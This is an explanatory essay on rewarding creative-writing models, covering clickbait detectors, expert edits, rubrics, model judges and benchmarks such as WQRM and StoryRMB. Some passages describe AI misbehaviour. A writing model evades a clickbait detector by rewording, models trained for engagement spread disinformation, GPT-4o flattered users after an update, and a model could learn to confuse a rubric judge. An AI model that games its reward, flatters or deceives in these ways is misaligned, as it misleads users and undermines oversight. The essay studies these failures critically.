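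A headline alone also isn't enough to tell whether it is clickbait. "How a Lisbon baker halved her energy bill" is clickbait only if the article never explains how she did it. A detector that sees only the headline can penalise a sensational style, but it needs the article to check whether the headline's promise is kept. Checking a novel's blurb in the same way means processing the whole novel.

Detectors also make mistakes, and a writing model can learn to exploit them by rewording its clickbait instead of dropping it. Suppose the teasing title's extra clicks are worth 0.405 points of reward, and the developer subtracts the detector's estimated probability of clickbait. The detector gives the teasing title 0.9 and the plain one 0.2, so the plain title wins by 0.295. If the model then writes another teasing title that attracts just as many clicks but gets only 0.3 from the detector, the new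 title beats the plain one by 0.305. Training at β = 0.1 would make it 21 times as likely as the plain title if the two started out equally likely.

A constraint reduces engagement less when the unwanted feature contributes little to it. *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025) trained a language model to make news more engaging while keeping a preferred editorial stance. It did this mainly by changing features that were strongly associated with polarisation but mattered less for engagement. Clickbait may be harder to remove this way, because withholding the answer is often what makes readers click.

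In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) try to constrain training with explanations instead of a list of forbidden words. A language model is given small batches of headline tests and proposes hypotheses about why the winners won, for example that readers respond to a story with a clear protagonist. The researchers test whether each hypothesis improves the headlines a model generates, search for the best set, and include that set in the instructions during fine-tuning. The drift penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and the hypotheses are meant to influence the direction.

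*From What Works to Why It Works* reports that this method reduced clickbait, exaggeration and the loss of vocabulary. Human evaluators preferred the resulting headlines 38% of the time and those from ordinary fine-tuning 31.5% of the time, so the guided model won about 55% of the comparisons that had a winner. Penalising clickbait directly did not improve every measure. The abstract's examples of useful hypotheses include curiosity gaps, in which a headline withholds something to make people wonder, so the method may remove words like "shocking" but keep the more effective clickbait technique. A preference between two headlines also doesn't show which article satisfied its readers.

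In Serra-Garcia's online experiments on communicating scientific findings, incentives to attract attention led to significantly less information in the text but no more factual errors, so fact-checking wouldn't catch this kind of clickbait. Interested readers looked for more information and ended up knowing more, but most readers didn't look further and ended up knowing less and holding more biased beliefs. A click-based reward would increase with the interested readers' clicks, with no penalty for the harm to the other readers.

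Language models under similar pressure may also make things up. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to compete for simulated audiences of shoppers, voters and social media users. In the social media task, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Language models played the audience, so the experiment doesn't show that real readers would have rewarded the same posts. But it suggests that telling a model to be honest only weakly constrains it when the reward favours something else.

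### When readers approve of flattery

Asking people to rate a text after they have read it would remove much of the advantage of a false promise. But it creates another problem, known as sycophancy, in which a chatbot flatters users and agrees with them too readily. OpenAI encountered this with an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later.

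OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and small tests with users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Several things changed at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

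Readers discover clickbait sooner than flattery. Someone who falls for a teasing title is disappointed within minutes and leaves, so reading time or a later rating may reveal the problem. A novice novelist who hears that her manuscript is brilliant may be delighted, give a thumbs-up and come back the next day. She discovers the problem only when agents reject the book, and by then her rating is already in the training data. Completion rates and ratings would therefore expose a good deal of clickbait but reward flattery.

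A story written for strangers can't flatter its readers as directly as comments on a user's own work can. It can still please them by confirming their beliefs or by sparing every character they like. Whether this is a fault depends on the reader, and many people choose romance novels partly because the ending will be happy.

### What carries over to stories

Nearly all these experiments used very short text. Upworthy tested headlines, Nextdoor limited its subject lines to about ten words, and Facebook's ads were mostly shorter than a page. None of the experiments trained a model to write stories or chapters with clicks or reading time as the reward. The mechanism and the headline results make it plausible that such training would produce fiction full of empty promises, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.

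With stories, click labels could fail in another way. If a site shows people only the title and first 50 words of a 2,000-word story, the other 97.5% of the text can't affect whether they click. A reward model trained to predict those clicks from the whole story may rely mostly on the opening, or on later features that happen to accompany good titles. Training against this reward model could then improve the first paragraph but shape the rest around accidental correlations.

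Engagement signals contain information about what people enjoy. A title alone won't keep anyone reading a 90,000-word novel for six hours. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) note in *Clickbait vs. Quality* that ranking content by engagement gives creators a reason to invest in quality as well as in clickbait. For many long texts, engagement signals are the only evidence that exists, so discarding them because some are misleading would leave no evidence about those texts.

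Serials probably offer the most useful click and attention signals, because a click on chapter nine is partly a judgement of chapter eight. A developer could reduce the advantage of a cliffhanger by giving chapter eight more credit for readers who reach chapter fifteen than for those who only open chapter nine. If chapter eight raised a question that the story never answered, some readers who opened chapter nine to find the answer would leave before chapter fifteen. But an author who keeps raising new questions before readers lose patience would still do well.

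Asking existing readers brief questions could help developers judge endings. If 50,000 people finish a serial and one in a hundred says whether the ending was satisfying, the developer gets 500 answers without paying anyone to read. Those 500 would not be typical readers, because most people who disliked the serial will have stopped earlier. The developer would also have to question people who gave up, who are harder to reach and less likely to reply.

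## Making expert judgements go further with edits, rubrics and model judges

Clicks cost almost nothing to collect but are weak evidence of whether a text is good. A careful expert comparison is better evidence but can cost about $100 for one pair of short stories. Developers therefore look for ways to get more training data out of each hour of expert reading. They can ask experts to correct a text instead of choosing between two, write down the experts' standards so that a model can apply them, or have a model judge make most of the comparisons and pay people to check it.

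### Labels from corrections

When an editor improves a paragraph, a developer can treat the edited version as preferred over the original. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a reward model on such pairs. Expert writers in an earlier project had edited 1,282 machine-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, making about eight changes to each. Every paragraph had a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In one paragraph, a narrator sits in a car in heavy rain, waiting for a phone call. The editor's changes, which included cutting a phrase about the rain drumming out a rhythm, raised the score from 3.3 to 7.0.

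Each edited paragraph yields four training examples. Two present the comparison, once in each order, and two present the original and edited versions separately, each with its own score. The 1,000 paragraphs set aside for training therefore became 4,000 examples. Including both orders stops the reward model from learning that the better text always comes second, although it adds no information about taste.

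Both versions describe the same events, so neither the topic nor the author's fame can decide the label. For the same reason, a reward model can't learn anything about plot from these labels. Labelling this way also assumes that the edited version is always better, but someone whose job is to make changes will probably change some sentences that were fine.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested the resulting Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements from five sources. Pairs from four sources appear twice, once in each order, and the chatbot answers from the fifth appear once, so there are 3,344 different pairs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices by WQRM, the AI detector Pangram and GPT-4o as a model judge.

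| Texts compared | Who decided which was better | Different pairs | WQRM | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* stories and AI stories | Three experts | 72 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 56.2 |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | Three professional writers | 603 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Acclaimed authors and student imitations | Nobody, the author wins by assumption | 150 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 47.7 |
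| Acclaimed authors and AI imitations | Nobody, the author wins by assumption | 560 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 7.5 |
| Chatbot answers to creative requests | Members of the public | 1,959 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.4 |
| Average of the five | | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 40.9 |

The AI imitations of acclaimed authors raise WQRM's average considerably, from 67.9% to 74.3%. Pangram, a program that only detects machine writing, gets all of these right. WQRM has learned more than detection, though, because it beats Pangram by 16 points on edited paragraphs and by 20 points on student imitations, which contain no machine writing. WQRM does no better than guessing on the one part labelled by members of the public, which fits the earlier finding that general readers and writers with MFA training often prefer different texts.

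Adding a written explanation of each choice to the training data also helped, raising a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's average from 57.6% with the edited pairs alone to 70.2%. Two professional writers supplied only five sample explanations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest in the same style.

In a test of WQRM against human judgement, GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. Versions of the two models that had learned from the experts' edits then wrote 20 revisions of each draft. For each draft, three of nine professional writers ranked the original, a randomly chosen revision and the revision with the highest WQRM score. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random revision and 2.26 for the original. The 300 rankings cost about $3,000.

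Overall, the writers agreed with WQRM on 66% of pairs. A single writer agreed only 55% of the time when the two scores differed by at most half a point, but 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore rely on WQRM when the scores are far apart and pay writers to judge pairs with close scores, though writers are also most likely to disagree with one another on those pairs.

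WQRM had been trained only on machine-written paragraphs and their edited versions, so the researchers doubted that it could recognise very good human writing. They added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, scored 10 each, and 80 published paragraphs by MFA students, scored 7.5 each. They based these scores on the writers' reputations, and nobody rated the paragraphs individually. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and language models 4.8 to 6.6 when the prompts contained little detail. The gap may be real, but it partly reflects the scores the researchers assigned for training.

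### Why a good judge of paragraphs failed on stories

Xia and colleagues later tested WQRM on a harder task, picking the best of four stories that averaged about 3,000 words. It was right 24.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The stories' length is the most obvious possible explanation, since WQRM was trained on paragraphs and never on judging whether an ending worked. It was also trained to recognise faults such as clichés and needless explanation. If all four stories were written by language models and had many of these faults, recognising them would do little to identify the best story.

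But that can't be the whole explanation. In 45% of the sets, the best story was by a person and the other three were by language models. If WQRM had picked out the human story as reliably as it picked out acclaimed authors' paragraphs, it would have scored at least 45% overall. The human stories came from r/WritingPrompts, so WQRM may have learned to reward literary polish that amateur forum writers often lack. A reward model that Xia and colleagues trained to prefer human stories to machine-written ones also did poorly, scoring below 30% on the same test. They suspect it learned superficial differences between the two kinds of text instead of quality.

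WQRM's low score may be partly due to the labels. Language models produced the original ranking for about a third of the sets, and GPT-4o's 37.8% on edited paragraphs shows that a model judge can prefer the text as it was before expert editing. The score therefore partly measures disagreement with model judges, but it is still a good reason to test WQRM on whole stories before using it for them.

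### Scoring by named criteria

Experts can write their standards down once as a rubric with criteria such as plot, characters and dialogue. A model judge can then score any number of stories on each criterion.

*Writer-R1* (2026) turns the separate scores into a reward with the formula

reward = sum of the scores / sum of the maximum scores

Suppose a judge gives a story 7 out of 10 for plot, 3 out of 5 for characters, 4 out of 5 for dialogue and 0 out of 10 for its ending. The reward is 14/30, or 0.47. The maximum scores act as weights, so the ending counts twice as much as the dialogue.

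Small technical choices can matter as much as the criteria. The *Writer-R1* program ignores any score that is negative or above its maximum. If the judge mistakenly gave the ending −1, the reward would rise to 14/20, or 0.70. If the judge returned no valid scores, the story would get 0.4, which is more than a bad story deserves. In principle, a writing model could therefore learn to produce stories that confuse the judge.

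A rubric makes it harder for one strong impression to decide the whole judgement, and a developer can see which criterion changed. But it misses whatever its author left out. Baldo and colleagues deal with this by adding named penalties during training. In their story-writing run, they added a penalty for garbled text at step 15, one at step 45 for stories of over 2,500 words that kept going past their natural end, and one at step 50 for sentimental epilogues that repeat the theme. An expert writing a rubric in advance might have anticipated the epilogues, but probably not stray foreign characters in the middle of a sentence.

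Some experts can score stories consistently without being able to explain how. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a way to infer the rubric from the scores. A language model studies an expert evaluator's scores and writes instructions that a weaker model can follow. The weaker model only needs to match the expert's advantages, meaning how far each story scores above or below the others in its group. If the expert gives three stories 4, 6 and 8 and the weaker model is stricter and gives them 1, 3 and 5, training receives the same signal. But the inferred rubric may contain the wrong reasons. If the expert's favourite stories also happened to be the longest, the rubric could reward length.

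### A few thousand choices by screenwriters

Another approach keeps the experts' choices and has a model supply the reasoning. *Rewarding Creativity*, which a team at Alibaba released in January 2026, starts from more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations. Professional screenwriters had chosen the better continuation in each pair but given no reasons. Each pair came with character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next.

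Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every pair twice, once in each order, and explained its verdicts. The researchers kept an explanation only if both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice. About 1,400 pairs passed, roughly a third, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing.

The researchers first trained Qwen models to imitate the surviving explanations. They then used the other screenwriter pairs for reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a verdict that matched the screenwriter's and −1 for one that didn't. They added pairs on which several language models had agreed in both orders. An appendix attributes the training preferences mainly to language models, though, so it is unclear how much of the data was human. The 500 test pairs did come from screenwriters:

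| Judge | Agreement with the screenwriters |
|---|---|
| Generative reward model, 32 billion parameters | 68.3% |
| Generative reward model, 7 billion parameters | 64.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model, 32 billion parameters | 54.1% |

With 500 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the lead over Claude is only moderately certain, while the lead over the Bradley-Terry model is much clearer. On the LitBench votes, however, a Bradley-Terry model did as well as the best generative one, and written reasoning made the results worse. One possible reason is that LitBench has about ten times as many pairs, enough for a reward model to learn the patterns without written reasoning.

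Later work hasn't settled whether reasoning helps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models that answer without reasoning did better in creative writing. But the standard they were measured against was a model that also answered without reasoning and had learned from Reddit votes, so their advantage may partly reflect that resemblance. The stories also became more alike in style during training, with or without reasoning.

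The Alibaba team then trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories. The team's reward model could only compare two stories, so they chose one story at random from each group and gave every other story a reward of +1 if it beat that one and −1 if it lost. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the new model's story in 59.1% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 25.4%, with ties in the rest. When only the reward model differed, the model trained with the generative reward model won 62.7% of the time against the one trained with the Bradley-Terry reward model. People made these comparisons, so they are better evidence than another model judge's score would be. However, the target stories in training were excerpts of at most 2,000 characters, so the result doesn't show whether the method works for a whole novel.

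Reward models fitted to human ratings also did slightly better than model judges at a related task, assessing feedback on stories. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), their scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgements of how constructive the feedback was, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble of model judges.

### Letting models rank and people check

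For their benchmark StoryRMB, Xia and colleagues used model judges to decide where human effort was most needed. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each wrote one story for each of 624 prompts. Four others, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, scored the stories on creativity, coherence, fluency, characterisation and relevance, and gave each story an overall score, which determined its ranking.

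The researchers measured how well two rankings agreed with Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

τ ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Four stories form six pairs, so if two judges order five pairs alike and one differently, τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. For each prompt, the researchers averaged τ over every pair of judges. When the average was below 0.6, meaning that two judges disagreed on more than 1.2 of the six story pairs on average, people ranked the stories from scratch. Otherwise, people saw the models' combined ranking and confirmed or corrected it.

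Together with the sets in which people only had to confirm that a human story was the best, the finished benchmark has 1,133 sets. Their labels came about in different ways:

| Number of sets | Share | How the best story was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 20% | People ranked four AI stories |
| 394 | 35% | Models ranked four AI stories and people checked the order |
| 509 | 45% | Researchers presumed the human story was best and people confirmed it |

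Only a fifth of the labels therefore began with a person's own ranking. People checked the others, but readers may be more likely to accept an order they are shown than to come up with it themselves. When a checker couldn't decide, the researchers kept the models' order, but they dropped every set of human stories on which people were unsure.

One result suggests that the labels for AI stories are very close to a model's own verdicts. Xia and colleagues used a common method of scoring stories with a model judge, and it picked the labelled best story in 94% of the AI-only sets. They took this as evidence that the method works. But even if it was right on all 394 sets that models had already ranked, it would also need to match people on about 84% of the sets they ranked from scratch. That would be remarkably high agreement on stories that four model judges had disagreed about. Either the method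 is unusually good or the annotators also tended to choose what a model would.

### AI stories, human stories and StoryReward

GPT-4o was the best existing judge on StoryRMB. It picked the labelled best story in 66.3% of sets, even though its own stories were among the candidates. Grok 3 reached 62.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.8%. Most conventional reward models did much worse, and one scored 14.9%, far below chance, which means it consistently gave high scores to rejected stories.

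Existing reward models did especially badly on sets that included a human story, so Xia and colleagues conclude that these models favour AI writing. The scoring method that reached 94% on AI-only sets reached just 54% on these. GPT-4o's preference for AI imitations over the acclaimed authors' own work also suggests a bias towards AI writing.

The size of the bias is harder to determine. The human story wins in all 509 sets, because the researchers kept no set in which an AI story was better. A detector that only told AI text from human text could therefore get every set right, while a fair judge would lose points wherever the annotators had overrated the human story. Some judges also favor human writing instead. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the best version of a model judge gave human narratives an average of 2.69 out of 5 and AI narratives 2.02.

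Training raised the score of Xia and colleagues' own reward model, StoryReward, from 53.5% to 75.0%. This version was built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A version based on Llama rose from 24.3% to 61.4%, below the scores of GPT-4o and Grok, which had no special training.

About half of StoryReward's training pairs contain no human judgement or human writing. In these pairs, either a model chose the better of two AI stories, or the researchers assumed that a larger model had written the better one. Another 10,000 pairs each contain two AI continuations of a human story, and the one written with access to the real continuation counts as better.

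The labels for the 30,000 pairs of a human original and an AI rewriting rely on the assumption that the original is better, which was checked on 20 samples. Even if all 20 confirmed it, as many as 14% of the labels, or about 4,200, could be wrong at the usual 95% confidence level. Xia and colleagues say that the rewritings deliberately damage the stories, but some of the published prompts are instructions to make a passage more poetic or to enhance it with inner conflict. If such a rewriting succeeded, the reward model would be trained to score the weaker version higher.

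These pairs were still useful. Replacing them with comparisons between a larger and a smaller model's stories lowered StoryReward's accuracy from 75.0% to 69.9%. Doing the same with the 6,000 pairs based on Douban readership lowered it by only about one point.

The strongest evidence for StoryReward comes from a test in which people had ranked all the candidates. For each of about 100 prompts, a Llama model wrote 16 stories, two annotators ranked them and a senior annotator settled disagreements. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward chose the lower-ranked story less than 30% of the time. But it may have picked up a new bias. The stories it chose on StoryRMB mixed very short and very long sentences more than the labelled best stories did, and the researchers suspect that it treats this feature of human prose as a sign of quality.

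### A judge that passed its test and then failed

A model judge can agree well with people on one set of stories and poorly on the next. This happened in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, a September 2026 study in which seven undergraduates compared 60 pairs of closely matched stories. One story in each pair came from a model trained to reason before answering. The students judged each pair on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity, and chose an overall favourite, making 2,520 judgements in total.

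The model judge combined Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-397B. It scored each story from 1 to 5 on the five criteria. For each criterion, it used the version that had best matched human ratings on 97 older stories. On most of those older stories, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the human ratings. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had used the same stories to choose the versions.

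On the new pairs, the judge and the readers parted ways:

| Story by | Compared with | Readers' overall votes for the first | Judge's choices of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, automatic reasoning effort | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |

The judge's choices are averages over the five criteria, while the readers' votes are a separate overall verdict. Comparing them criterion by criterion narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The reasoning models won 58.0% of the readers' judgements and 89.0% of the judge's.

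The researchers tested five versions of the judge separately, three based on Llama 3.1, and each favoured the reasoning models, by between 77.5% and 96.3%, so no single model was responsible. It would have been easy to mistake their agreement for reliability. Qwen3.5, the most recent of the three base models, was the most one-sided, so replacing an old judge with a newer one doesn't necessarily bring the scores closer to readers' tastes.

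The judge preferred the reasoning models' stories in 59 of 60 comparisons, though by only 0.41 points on average. A reward model fitted to that win rate would give those stories a reward 4.1 points higher than the others, while one fitted to the readers' 55.2% preference rate would give them a reward 0.2 points higher. If both kinds of story started out equally likely, a model trained at β = 1 would produce the reasoning models' kind 98% of the time with the judge's labels and 55% of the time with the readers'.

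Sentence length may explain part of the difference. The judge's engagement scores tended to be lower for stories with longer sentences (a correlation of −0.70), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. But readers also chose the reasoning model's story more often when its sentences were shorter than the other story's, so the judge's scores may overstate a preference that readers share.

A preference for predictable text is a less likely cause. The reasoning models' stories were harder for Llama 3.1 to predict than the others. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) also found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable stories when it acts as a judge. The stories in that experiment were very short, at most 220 tokens.

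### Checking the judge

Some weaknesses of model judges can be detected without human readers. Lu and colleagues had a judge assess the same creative work three times and got consistent verdicts in only 40% of cases. The wording of the question also matters. In a pilot for *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, asking which story was "better" worked after asking which was "more creative" had failed. A judge may also favour whichever story comes first, so in *EnGRICH*, Li and colleagues presented each LitBench test pair in both orders and averaged the accuracy.

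Repeating and reversing questions can make a model judge consistent, but its judgements can still differ from people's preferences. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared model and human scores for stories written by people. For surprise, Kendall's tau was 0.01, so the model's scores were practically unrelated to the human scores. The correlations for seven other qualities were statistically significant but weak.

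Many of the model judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. Claude Opus 5.5's result on Jung and An's headline tests is recent, but it covers only the model's predictions of clicks, not its judgement of stories.

Developers need human verdicts on the kind of stories a judge will score, whichever judge they use. Suppose a model judge labels 50,000 pairs of 2,000-word stories, and three people read a random sample of 500 pairs. At $25 an hour, the sample costs about $12,500, compared with $1.2 million for having people label every pair. If the judge matches the human majority on 70% of the sample, the standard error is about two percentage points, which is small enough to identify a poor judge.

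A developer needs to repeat the check during training, because the writing model changes and the judge then has to compare stories unlike those in the sample. Ten checks would cost $125,000, about a tenth of the cost of labelling every pair by hand. For novels, a single check of 500 pairs would cost $470,000, so the developer would have to use a much smaller sample or test the judge on chapters and hope that the result holds for whole books.
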